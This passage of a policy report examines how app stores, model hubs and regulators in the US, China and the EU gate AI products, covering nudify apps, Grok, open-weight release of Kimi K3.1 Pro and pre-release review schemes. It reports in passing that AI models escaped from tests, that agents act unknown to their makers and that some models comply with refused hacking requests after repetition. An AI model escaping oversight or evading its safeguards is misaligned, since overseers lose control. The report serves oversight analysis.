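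The Tech Transparency Project, the research arm of the nonprofit Campaign for Accountability, found 55 apps in Google Play and 47 in the App Store that could easily make sexualized images of women without their consent. The nonprofit published the count in its *TTP Report* on January 27, 2026. The apps had more than 700 million downloads and had earned more than $117 million, according to Engadget's *Apple and Google reportedly still offer dozens of AI ‘nudify’ apps*. One of them, DreamFace, was rated for ages 13 and up in Google's store and 9 and up in Apple's.

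The download figure overstates the abuse, because many people use face-swapping apps for jokes. The count of apps is also weak evidence of how strict the reviewers were. Investigators would have found 47 apps whether Apple had rejected 953 of 1,000 such submissions or only 3 of 50.

A second investigation in April produced stronger evidence against the stores. When researchers searched for words such as "nudify" and "undress", nearly 40% of the top results were apps that could create altered images of women, according to Tech Newsday's *Apple, Google search tools flagged for surfacing “nudify” deepfake apps* (2026). Autocomplete sometimes suggested such apps, and the first App Store result for "deepfake" was an advertisement for an app that could put a person's face onto other images. Apple and Google could have found these apps by searching their own stores, so the difficulty of inspecting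 an AI model can't explain why the apps were still available.

After the April report, Apple said it had removed 15 apps and contacted the developers of six others, according to Shopifreaks' *Apple and Google promoted nudify deepfake apps* (2026). Android Authority reports that Google said it doesn't allow apps with sexual content and that its enforcement was continuing. In May a coalition of 55 civil society groups asked state attorneys general to take legal action against both companies, according to EPIC (2026), a privacy group that joined the call.

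#### San Francisco's demand

On July 16 David Chiu, San Francisco's city attorney, sent Apple and Google letters about 13 face-swapping apps, eight in the App Store and five in Google Play. He gave the companies 28 days to remove the apps and cut ties with their developers, according to Malwarebytes' *AI nudify apps spark legal scrutiny of Apple and Google’s profits* (2026). TechSpot reports that he accused the stores of "aiding and abetting" the sale of illegal images by hosting the apps, processing in-app payments and taking a share of the money.

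Malwarebytes notes that the case concerns payments, not content moderation. Chiu probably focused on payments because a federal law, Section 230, protects online services from most claims over content that other people provide. A store that handles the sale and keeps part of the price is more involved than one that only lists an app. If courts accepted this argument, Apple and Google would have a strong reason to act whenever an official named an app, but less reason to look for harmful apps themselves. The letters were demands, not court orders, so they didn't settle whether the argument is right.

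Apple changed its guidelines on October 16. Engadget's *Apple updates App Store rules* reports that developers whose apps host user-generated content must now filter out intimate images of people who did not consent, and remove any that get past the filter. The rule's wording covers apps that let people create or generate material as well as share it, according to *Apple cambia le regole dell'App Store* (2026), an Italian news report. Apple had already banned undressing apps, so the change mainly gives it clearer grounds for removing a general image app whose developer lets people make such images with it.

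### Grok

In early 2026, users of Musk's social network X shared sexualized images of women and children that they had made with Grok, many of them from photographs of real people. Grok was available within the X app and as a separate app, and the app stores carried both.

Three Democratic senators, Ron Wyden, Ed Markey and Ben Ray Luján, asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok until the problem was fixed. In a letter published by Wyden's office, they argued that inaction would undermine the companies' claims in court that their stores are safer than direct downloads. They contrasted the delay with how quickly the stores had removed other apps. In October 2025, for example, Apple removed ICEBlock, which let people report sightings of immigration agents, after the Justice Department asked it to.

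Google's own rules seemed to require it to remove Grok from Google Play. Its *Inappropriate Content* policy bans apps that "claim to undress people" and sexual deepfakes of people who did not consent. In January, *Apps like Grok are explicitly banned under Google’s rules* pointed out that Grok closely fitted this description but was still in the store, with a rating suitable for teenagers.

Apple said little in public but was putting pressure on xAI. The public learned of this in April, when NBC News obtained a letter from Apple to the senators. Several outlets reported the letter's account:

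1. Apple contacted the teams behind X and Grok after complaints and news coverage. It found that both apps broke its rules and demanded a plan for better moderation, according to 9to5Mac.
2. The developers submitted an update to Grok, which Apple rejected because the changes didn't go far enough.
3. They submitted new versions of both apps. Apple decided that X had largely fixed its problems but Grok had not, as MacDailyNews' *Apple threatened to remove xAI’s Grok from its App Store* (2026) reports. It rejected Grok again and warned that it might remove the app.
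4. After further changes, Apple approved a later version of Grok, according to Kanchwala (2026), in *Apple Accuses Elon Musk's X App Of 'Still' Making Non-Consensual Deepfakes*. X said that it prohibits such misuse and had added several moderation measures.

Apple thus got a powerful developer to make changes without a lawsuit or a new law. It rejected two versions and gave xAI a chance to correct each one, but Grok stayed available during the talks, unlike a new drug under FDA review. Apple became involved only after the images had spread, so this was more post-market monitoring than pre-market review.

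Outsiders also can't tell how much safer Grok became. Some of xAI's earlier moderation changes were easy to bypass, according to MacRumors' *Apple Threatened to Pull Grok From App Store Over Sexualized Images* (2026). Apple did not announce how it tested the final version or how often Grok could still fail.

### What a reviewer can see

Apple requires developers to give its reviewers full access, including a working account and live servers. Reviewers can therefore type in requests, read the answers, and compare the app with its description, age rating and screenshots. They normally can't see the model's weights, its training data, or the instructions and filters on the developer's servers.

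App reviewers see only a small sample of an app's outputs. Suppose an image app's filter blocks 98% of attempts to undress someone in a photo. A reviewer who tries 20 times has about a 67% chance of seeing no failures. If users make 10,000 such attempts a day, the app will produce about 200 of these images.

A hosted model can also change after approval without a new submission. Apple bars apps from downloading code that changes their features, but the model sends back text or pictures instead of code. Take a face-swapping app that Apple approved for putting people into film posters:

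| Change after approval | Does the store get a new version to review? | Does it break Apple's rules? |
|---|---|---|
| The developer adds a button for video | Yes | No, if the developer describes the new feature |
| The server switches on a hidden "undress" button | No | Yes |
| The developer weakens the filter on its server | No | Yes, if the app no longer has adequate safeguards |
| The company that supplies the model replaces it | No | Not by itself, but the developer is responsible for the new model's output |

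Apple's October revision makes its ban on hidden features more explicit. Developers who disguise a feature, for example by scrambling the app's code, can lose the app and their account. *Apple cambia le regole dell’App Store* raises the concern that automated scanners might mistake ordinary code compression for disguise. Scanning the file also can't detect the last two changes in the table, because they happen on a server.

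The best remedy would be to test apps again after approval without telling the developer. Testers would need ordinary accounts, because a dishonest developer could give a harmless version to any account it recognized as Apple's. This wouldn't be very expensive for image apps. If a store had 5,000 such apps and sent each one 20 requests a month, it would have 100,000 results a month to check, and software could do most of the sorting. Testing for dangerous advice in long conversations would take much more work.

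Apple also controls the operating system, which gives it another way to limit AI apps. On Macs, a setting called Full Disk Access can expose all of a user's files, mail and messages to an app. Apple plans to make this access harder to grant by accident, partly because AI agents are becoming more capable. Such a limit still applies if the developer changes the model. It can protect the user's files, but it can't stop a remote server from making a fake photograph of someone else.

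### The stores' incentives

The undressing apps in the April investigation probably survived because finding them was a low priority until someone outside the company complained. Apple acted on Grok after news coverage, and it removed apps in April after the researchers' report. Critics often point to the commissions, but that money probably isn't the reason. The apps had earned more than $122 million over their lifetimes, according to Shopifreaks. A 30% commission on all of it would have given the stores about $37 million between them, while Apple alone has annual revenue of over $400 billion.

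Grok was a harder case because Apple had a conflict of interest. In August 2025 Musk accused Apple of promoting OpenAI's ChatGPT over Grok in the App Store and threatened to sue (Nolan, 2025, *Elon Musk broadens his long-running feud with OpenAI’s Sam Altman*). European Union competition regulators had already fined Apple 500 million euros in April 2025 for stopping developers from directing users to cheaper offers, and nearly $2 billion in 2024 over music streaming (Fortune, 2025).

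If Apple had removed Grok in January, Musk could have called it another attack on a competitor. A conflict of interest can therefore make a store too lenient as well as too strict. Google has the same problem because it reviews chatbots that compete with Gemini. A public agency would have no rival product to protect, but the events of June 2026 show that it might face political pressure instead.

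These suspicions are harder to check because app stores usually publish only yearly totals, not individual decisions. Outsiders therefore can't compare Grok's treatment with that of a small developer whose app did the same thing. Apple also leaves room for personal judgment by writing in its guidelines that it will reject content that goes "over the line" and that developers will know where the line is.

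The stores could publish a short notice whenever they threaten to remove a widely used AI app, stating the rule at issue, the change they want and the deadline. The notice would not need to include source code or details that help people get around a filter. A notice about Grok in January would have warned parents and let researchers test whether xAI's changes worked.

### When the law makes the store check ages

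Some states have begun to require part of this private system by law. Texas passed its App Store Accountability Act, SB 2420, in 2025, and Utah and Louisiana have similar laws. A federal judge blocked the Texas law that December, but a later ruling lifted the block. Apple began applying the law to new accounts in Texas on June 4, 2026.

If a 15-year-old in Texas opens an Apple account and wants to install a homework chatbot, Apple must check the user's age, and a parent or guardian must agree before the download. The parent must also approve purchases inside the app, and can withdraw consent later. The chatbot's developer can ask Apple for the user's age group. If the developer makes a significant change, such as adding a romantic companion, the parent must consent again.

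The store must now do these checks, but Apple lets the developer judge whether a change is significant. A developer that replaces its model with one that talks to teenagers very differently might call this a routine improvement, and then nobody would ask the parent. Parents also depend on accurate age ratings, and a 9-and-up rating for DreamFace would have wrongly reassured them.

Parental consent is also a poor remedy for undressing apps, because the person harmed is usually not the one who installed the app. A parent who stops a teenager from downloading an app can't prevent an adult, or another child whose parents agreed to the download, from using it on that teenager's photograph.

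The main objection to these laws concerns free speech and privacy. To identify minors, a store must check everyone's age, including adults'. The judge who blocked the Texas law compared it to making every bookstore check the age of every customer at the door. Apple has objected that people would have to hand over sensitive information even to download a weather app. Supporters reply that one check at the store is easier for families and exposes less data than separate checks by hundreds of apps. That is a good argument for apps that need an age limit, but it doesn't justify age checks for the many harmless apps that don't need one. A narrower law could require checks only for certain kinds of app, such as AI companions.

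### Stores as enforcers of a public licence

App stores already enforce some decisions that public agencies make. In Brazil, Apple accepts betting apps only from companies with a government licence. Google's *Developer Program Policy* (2026) requires personal loan apps in India to be on a list from the central bank. Apple requires drug dosage calculators to come from a drug manufacturer, hospital or other approved body, or to have approval from the FDA or a foreign equivalent.

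An AI agency could use the stores in the same way. It would test and license models, and the stores would refuse any app whose developer couldn't show that its model was licensed. Apple and Google would then not have to judge a competitor's model, and small developers could rely on a single review of the model they all use. The stores still couldn't confirm which model an app was using on its servers, so the agency would need the power to inspect the developer's records. Developers could also skip the stores and offer their apps on the web. Apple suggests this in its guidelines, writing that "there is always the open Internet" for developers whose apps don't fit its rules.

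## Can a gate hold when a model is available elsewhere?

A refusal keeps a product from people only if they have few other ways to get it. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, tracked 181 websites that undress people in photographs. The sites averaged more than 40 million unique visitors a month between December 2025 and March 2026, according to 444's *Mától tilos a meztelenítő AI-appok használata* (2026), a Hungarian news report. Apple and Google could remove every app that does this from their stores without affecting these sites.

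### Five places to refuse a model

Besides app stores and websites, people can reach a model through a programming interface, rented cloud servers, or a model hub, a site where people share models for download.

| Place | Who controls it | What they can see | How people could still get the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone store | Apple or Google | The app, its description and a sample of its answers | From the developer's website |
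| Website | The developer | Every request and answer | From a copy of the site under another name or in another country |
| Programming interface | The developer or a reseller | Each customer's account, requests and answers | Through another customer's account or product |
| Cloud provider | The company that rents out the chips | Who rents how many chips and for how long, but usually not what the model is doing | From a provider in another country, or on their own machines |
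| Model hub | Hugging Face or a similar company | The files, their description and the number of downloads | From another hub, or from someone who has a copy |

A hosted model's website, programming interface and phone app all depend on servers that the developer controls, so a single order to the developer can close all three, as happened with Fable 5 in June. A refusal by a store or a hub closes only one route.

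An order also has to reach someone within the government's jurisdiction. A state can block a foreign site on its own networks, as China did with Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi But Not of Biden*. But a block also cuts people off from the site's harmless models, and determined users can often get around it.

Governments can also pressure the companies that help people find or pay for a product. An EU ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent took effect on December 2, 2026. The same day, the European Commission asked Google Search and Meta, as well as the two app stores, how they keep undressing apps from spreading, according to *Regulamentul UE privind inteligența artificială interzice aplicațiile de „nudificare” neconsensuală*, a Romanian news report.

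### How model hubs moderate uploads

Gorwa and Veale (2023), in *Moderating model marketplaces*, studied how Hugging Face, the software site GitHub and the image-model site Civitai dealt with harmful uploads. Anyone could open an account and upload a powerful model with almost no restrictions. The sites mostly acted after someone complained.

In 2022, a YouTuber trained a language model on more than 130 million posts from an internet forum known for hate speech, then uploaded it to Hugging Face. Three days later, the company's chief executive said the model could stay if its maker added warnings and switched off the online demo. Hugging Face had no content policy for such a case. Its staff eventually blocked the model completely because they couldn't ensure that people would use it only for research.

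Gorwa and Veale describe three things a moderator can judge: what the uploader intended, how people have misused the model, and what people could do with it. Intent is the easiest to judge because the title and description often reveal it, but an uploader can disguise it. Civitai promised that a person would check new images from models of real people, but the check depended on uploaders labelling those models honestly. Judging the other two takes investigation or testing, which a small company may not afford.

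Hubs generally preferred to make a model harder to use rather than remove it. They could switch off the demo, require an account, or make users accept a licence and give their contact details. These steps may deter casual users, but Hugging Face didn't verify the contact details, and anyone who had downloaded a model could use it elsewhere.

Hugging Face has also removed content on questionable grounds because of a licence. In 2023 it took down a model that imitated Xi Jinping's singing voice, because the licence of the underlying software prohibited political use. A hub that enforces whatever conditions a developer writes into a licence can remove satire as well as abuse.

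Hubs have since come under much more pressure. In May 2025 Civitai banned models of real people, citing new laws and facing demands from payment companies. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that users saved copies and uploaded more than 5,000 of the models to Hugging Face. When Transformer sent Hugging Face links to some models of this kind, the company removed only some of them, according to *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*.

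In July 2026 AI Forensics, a European research group, tested nine popular image-editing models on Hugging Face's Spaces, web pages where visitors can run a model without installing it. *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) reports that seven undressed a woman in response to a single six-word request. The researchers also examined nearly 500 Spaces and found signs of output checks in 3% of them. When they put up their own Spaces, without advertising them for sexual use, 73% of the requests were sexual. Most of those asked the tool to undress or sexualise someone, and nearly 7% involved a minor.

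Two days later Senator Maggie Hassan asked Hugging Face how it reviewed such tools before they went public. In her letter, published by the Joint Economic Committee (2026), she noted that the company had reportedly said it could not filter requests or scan output across its whole platform. In August, AI Forensics ran a prototype that automatically found Spaces able to make these images. The prototype tests each tool instead of every picture it produces, so Hugging Face could run a similar check before a Space opens and repeat it later. Such a check would be much less useful for downloaded models, because users can change them afterwards.

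### Why nobody can recall downloaded weights

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that a developer can correct or switch off a hosted model, but permanently loses that control once it publishes the weights. The developer can still train the model to refuse dangerous requests, but someone with the weights can often undo that training easily.

Removing a popular file from a hub can slow its spread but not reverse it. GitHub removed copies of DeepNude, a program that makes people in photos appear nude, in 2019, but Gorwa and Veale found that several copies were still on GitHub in the fall of 2023.

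Open weights also have benefits. A hospital or company can run the model without sending its data to anyone else, and the developer can't later change or withdraw that copy. Researchers can study the model's inner workings, including for safety. If a gate refused all open weights, people would lose these benefits even for models that pose little danger.

### The case of Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 23, 2026. At first people could use it only through Moonshot's own apps, website and programming interface. On November 4 Moonshot published the weights on Hugging Face.

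Moonshot had made the model worse at hacking by removing material related to cyberattacks from its training data and reinforcement learning tasks, while keeping its general programming skills. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the finished model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures. Moonshot said it did not want to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

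Kimi K3.1 Pro was still much better at hacking than its predecessor, Kimi K3, which scored 33% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). The filtering therefore removed about a sixth of the improvement. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 85.7% on the same test (IT之家, *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, a Chinese news report). Someone with the weights could also train Kimi on the kind of material Moonshot left out.

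#### What an American agency could have done

An agency could have tested the model before November 4. The American and British testing centers, CAISI and UK AISI, had done this with Kimi K3, which Moonshot launched on July 16 and planned to release as open weights by July 27. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published on July 23, reports that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, while the best American models completed 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. Moonshot released the weights after the assessment was published.

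With Kimi K3.1 Pro, testers would have had 12 days. If they had decided that the model was too dangerous to publish, an American agency with suitable legal powers could have ordered Hugging Face, which is based in New York, not to host the files. It could also have barred American cloud companies from running the model and told Apple and Google to remove the Kimi app, but it could not have ordered a company in Beijing to keep the weights secret.

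If a model hub had refused *Kimi K3*, Moonshot AI would have had other ways to distribute the weights. GitCode, a Chinese hub, also carries the model, and one copy would have been enough for others to share. IT之家 reports that the compressed weights take up about 1.4 terabytes, which someone with a gigabit connection could download in about three hours.

Running the model takes more effort, because it needs at least 18 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each just to hold the compressed weights. At $2 an hour per chip, that is $36 an hour, too expensive for most casual users but not for a criminal group. American cloud providers could refuse to rent chips to people running the model, but they would first have to know which model a customer was using. Customers could also rent chips abroad. American control over chip sales would not necessarily prevent this, since Huawei has announced that its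 chips can run Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026).

The agency would have more influence over large businesses. The American chip company NVIDIA has offered the older model on its own platform since August 20, according to its *Kimi K3* (2026). NVIDIA and most other American companies that use the model would almost certainly obey a ban. Moonshot's licence also requires hosting companies with more than $20 million in annual revenue to sign a separate agreement, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*, so Moonshot has reason to know who its biggest commercial hosts are.

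The agency's best option might have been to let Moonshot sell its hosted service in the United States only if the open-weight version passed a hacking test. That would have rewarded the kind of filtering that Moonshot did voluntarily, but it would have worked only if Moonshot valued American sales more than publishing the model as it wished. The Chinese government has more direct power over the company. In October it proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malware and restricting exports of tools that find software flaws.

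### How long a gate would delay access

Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on its overall index of ability.

Other measurements give somewhat longer gaps. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model released in June, was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. In hacking, it matched a Claude model released four months earlier. AISI put the gap in hacking at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. AISI warned that these results don't predict whether open models will catch up as quickly with the unusually large advances that closed models made in April 2026.

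Open models may be further behind than public tests suggest. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones. The private tests are probably better evidence of general ability, because developers have not seen the questions.

Suppose an American company finishes a hosted model 4 to 7 months before a comparable open-weight model appears. If the agency takes 30 days to review the American model, customers get it 3 to 6 months before the open one. If the agency takes 10 months, as the FDA does for a standard new drug, they get it 3 to 6 months after the open one. If the agency refuses the American model permanently, it delays public access to that level of ability by 4 to 7 months.

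The delay might be longer in practice, because some developers train their models on answers from a competitor's model and would have less to copy if the competitor's best model stayed unreleased. The delay would be shorter if an open-weight developer had already matched the ability that worried the agency.

### Why a few months can still matter

AISI describes the gap as preparation time for the people who defend computer systems, and Anthropic gave selected organizations Mythos Preview first for the same reason. Defenders have to use that time well, and four extra months do little for a company that takes six months to install a security fix. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that the open-weight GLM 5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases. The fixes were already public, but users had not yet received the updates.

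A gate can also reduce how many people use a harmful product, even if determined users find another source. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* expected the ban to significantly hamper people who make sexual deepfakes, at least for a while. Users moved thousands of the banned models to Hugging Face, but some had already complained that models there were harder to browse because the site didn't show what each one produced.

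When a model is available elsewhere, a gate helps most against harms that grow with the number of users. If 10,000 people would use an undressing tool from a phone store but only 500 would install one from elsewhere themselves, removing it from the store prevents 95% of that use.

When groups try to make a weapon with a model's help, one success can be a disaster. Suppose ten groups try, and each has a 2% chance of succeeding. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 18%. If a gate stopped seven of the groups, the chance would fall to about 6%. The real reduction would probably be smaller, since the three groups that got past the gate would tend to be the most skilled.

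Refusing to approve a hosted model can also push people towards a less safe one. AISI found that DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model, occasionally refused hacking tasks but complied after a few repeated requests. Before rejecting a hosted model, an agency should check whether people can already download an equally dangerous one. If they can, requiring better safeguards on the hosted model would usually protect the public more than keeping it off the market, because its provider can at least watch for misuse.

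## How do China and the European Union check AI before it reaches users?

In China, a company must file a public chatbot with the internet regulator before launch, and the review focuses on the content of the chatbot's answers. The European Union requires a check before sale only for AI in certain sensitive uses, and most companies will do that check themselves. Companies can release general-purpose models in the EU without approval, but since August 2026 the EU's AI Office has been able to demand that a company change or withdraw a model.

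### How a chatbot reaches the Chinese public

China's basic rules for generative AI services took effect in August 2023 and are available in English in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). They require any service with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" to go through a security assessment and a filing. That wording is broad enough to include almost any chatbot open to the public.

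In China, a company files its algorithm with the central office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, and files the AI service itself with the regulator's provincial office (Yin, Deng and colleagues, *Cybersecurity 2026*). A company that builds an app on another firm's filed model only has to register the app locally.

A Chinese national standard in force since November 2025 describes how to do the assessment. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, translated it as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). The standard is formally a recommendation, but the authorities use it to support filing. Alibaba's cloud business, Baidu and DeepSeek helped draft it.

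The first check comes before training, when the company samples each source of training data and rejects any source in which more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". After filtering, people check at least 4,000 items of each type of data, such as text or images, and at least 96% must be acceptable.

The company then writes banks of test questions, which it must update at least once a month, and tests the finished model on a random selection.

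| Test | Questions | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Are the answers safe? | At least 1,000, from a bank of 2,000 or more | At least 90% of answers contain none of 31 listed risks |
| Does the chatbot refuse when it should? | At least 300, from a bank of 500 or more | It refuses at least 95% |
| Does it answer when it should? | At least 300, from a bank of 500 or more | It refuses no more than 5% |

The company also needs a library of at least 10,000 keywords, updated weekly, to catch banned material. After launch, it must monitor what users type and suspend people who repeatedly enter illegal content. It must test the model again after an important update, but it can run the tests itself.

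### What the Chinese review screens for

Eight of the 31 risks come under violations of "socialist core values". They include inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, promoting separatism and harming the national image, along with terrorism, pornography and false information. Nine more concern discrimination. The others include copyright infringement, breaches of privacy and, for services in fields such as medicine, seriously inaccurate answers.

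To pass China's review, a chatbot must answer some questions about the country's political system, history and "heroic martyrs" without producing banned content, so it can't pass by declining to discuss politics. The review therefore enforces the government's political views as well as ordinary safety rules. An agency elsewhere could use the same question banks and pass marks to control political speech, so a law that creates such an agency should limit the subjects it may test.

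The limit on refusals is worth copying, because it stops a company from passing with a chatbot that refuses almost everything.

The pass marks are less useful because they average results across all risks. Suppose a bank of 2,000 questions includes 50 about terrorism, the minimum for that risk. A random selection of 1,000 would include about 25 of them. A chatbot that failed all 25 but gave safe answers to everything else would score 97.5%, well above the pass mark. It could also pass the refusal test, where about 12 of 300 questions would concern terrorism and the standard allows 15 failures. Officials who asked their own questions would probably notice the problem, but a separate pass mark for each serious risk would be safer.

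The 31 risks also don't specifically cover help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, or a model escaping human control. Moonshot went beyond this standard when it decided to make Kimi K3.1 Pro worse at hacking.

### How China uses app stores

Apple began removing ChatGPT-style apps from its Chinese store about two weeks before the 2023 rules took effect. It told the developer of one, OpenCat, that ChatGPT lacked the permits to operate in China, according to TechCrunch. Apple only had to know that the service behind the app had no permit, and did not have to judge whether OpenCat gave harmful answers.

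China has since written the stores' role into its regulations. Under AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025), in force since September 1, 2025, a store that reviews a new app must ask whether it provides generative AI. If it does, the store must check the developer's materials on labeling. The developer of an image app, for example, has to put a visible notice on its pictures and hidden information in the files. The rule does not require the store to create pictures and see whether the labels appear.

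China's rules for AI companions go further. Since July 15, 2026, app stores have had to verify that a companion app has completed its safety assessment and any required filing before listing it, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). Providers must assess the service before launch and again when it reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. They may not offer virtual partners or virtual family members to minors.

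The provincial regulator reviews these assessment reports in writing once a year, so a companion app could reach users before any official has examined its report closely. Fines are at most 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), so removal from the app stores is a greater threat to a popular app.

### Sensitive uses in the European Union

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, classifies AI systems as high-risk mainly based on their use. Before they can be sold, high-risk systems need a conformity assessment to show that they meet the legal requirements.

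A company that sells software for ranking job applicants would check its own quality controls and technical documents, sign a declaration that the product complies, and add the CE mark, which also appears on toys and electrical goods. No outside body would have to review the software first. Article 43, as published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, applies this self-check to every stand-alone category of high-risk system except biometrics, which includes software that identifies people by their faces.

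According to VDE, a German engineering association, a biometrics company can check its own product only if it has applied official technical standards or specifications. Otherwise it needs an accredited private organization, known under the EU's AI Act as a notified body. The notified body examines the company's quality management system and technical documents, according to the European Commission's *Annex VII*. A public authority does this instead for systems that police or immigration authorities will use.

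| High-risk system | Who checks it | Required from |
|---|---|---|
| Software for hiring, education, credit or similar uses | The company | December 2, 2027 |
| Biometric system that follows official standards | The company or an accredited body | December 2, 2027 |
| Biometric system that does not fully follow them | An accredited body | December 2, 2027 |
| AI inside a regulated product, such as a medical device | Whoever checks that product under existing law | August 2, 2028 |

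The stand-alone systems were due to come under these rules on August 2, 2026. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that an amendment postponing the dates entered into force on July 27. The AI Act therefore doesn't yet require a conformity assessment for hiring software, although other laws already require checks on products such as medical devices.

The Act also requires a new assessment when an update substantially modifies a system, unless the company planned and documented the change in advance. This exception resembles the FDA's change control plans, but for most stand-alone systems the company would approve its own plan.

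### General-purpose models in the European Union

A developer can release a general-purpose model in the EU without prior approval. The developer must document the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. More duties apply if the model poses a "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training takes more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The Commission, the EU's executive, can also place individual smaller models in this category.

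A developer must tell the Commission once it knows it is developing such a model. It must then assess and reduce the risks, protect the model from theft, and report serious incidents. Most of the relevant companies have signed a voluntary code of practice that gives more detail. Under the code, a developer reports its risk assessment to the AI Office around the time of release, but it does not have to wait for the office's verdict before releasing the model.

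The AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Office can demand information, test a model, require safety measures, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue. It can also tell a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Lawfare's *How Much Power does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* notes that the Office's evaluations can include access to source code.

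For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, the largest fine would be $1.5 billion. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill's fine of $1 million a day would take more than four years to reach that amount.

If the AI Office suspected that a new hosted model was dangerous, it would usually start by discussing the model with its provider and requesting documents, and might then run its own tests. Customers could use the model in the meantime.

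#### What the AI Office has done so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to August 24, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives August 29. One set covered security, outside testing and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks.

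In October, Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, named OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients of requests for information, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. She said a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market, but the AI Act lets the company decide first whether to release it.

On November 6 the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about models that had escaped from tests, asking how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) says the companies had filed incident reports, but Virkkunen said the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. The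 AI Office was still analyzing the answers to its first requests. Virkkunen said formal investigations were possible but announced no fine or restriction on any model.

Virkkunen described outside testing of very capable models as an obligation under the AI Act, but CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by a Washington think tank, finds that the Act's text does not mandate it. The code of practice does ask for outside evaluation in many cases, so the disagreement matters most for companies that have not signed the code.

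### The DeepSeek cases

Two privacy regulators tried to limit access to the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek in 2025, and both cases involved app stores.

In South Korea, the Personal Information Protection Commission recommended that DeepSeek suspend its app while the commission examined how it handled personal data. DeepSeek agreed, and new downloads stopped on February 15. People who already had the app could keep using it, and the website stayed open. In April the commission found that DeepSeek had sent users' data, including the text of their requests, to companies in China and the United States without proper consent. DeepSeek revised its privacy policy, and the app returned to the stores on April 28.

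Berlin's data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, concluded that DeepSeek was unlawfully sending users' data to China. In May she asked the company to meet the EU's conditions for such transfers or withdraw the app from German stores. When it did neither, she reported the app to Apple and Google on June 27 as illegal content. EU law required the two companies to consider her notice promptly but did not require them to agree with it. Neither company announced a removal in the following months.

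The South Korean regulator got further because DeepSeek cooperated and could fix the problem itself. Kamp asked two stores to enforce a legal finding against a company that had ignored it. For stores to enforce such decisions reliably, the law has to let regulators issue binding orders and let developers appeal them.

Neither case tested whether DeepSeek's answers were dangerous. Because DeepSeek's model was also available as open weights, a German company could avoid the privacy problem by running the model on its own servers.

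### Speed, secrecy and scope

In February 2026 Beijing's authorities said that guiding companies individually had cut the average filing time to two months, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). That is much shorter than the FDA's target of about ten months for a new drug. But the 2023 rules set no deadline for a decision, so a company can't rely on the average.

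The process also handles many products. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reports that by the end of 2025, 748 services had completed national filing and local offices had registered 435 apps built on filed models. Digital Policy Alert's figures for January and February (*Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services*) and for March and April bring the totals to 868 services and 530 apps.

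Many products evidently reach users without following the rules. In the first phase of a 2026 campaign, the regulator took action against more than 14,000 AI products, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly bulletin from the Chinese law firm Merits & Tree. The campaign shows that China also relies heavily on enforcement after release. The total probably includes many small tools very unlike a filed chatbot, so it isn't a failure rate for the review.

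The EU's system delays companies less, since a self-check has no queue and a general-purpose model needs no approval, but the public has waited longer for its protections. Hiring software will not need a conformity assessment until more than three years after the AI Act became law. The AI Office asked its questions on November 6, nearly four months after the Hugging Face breach.

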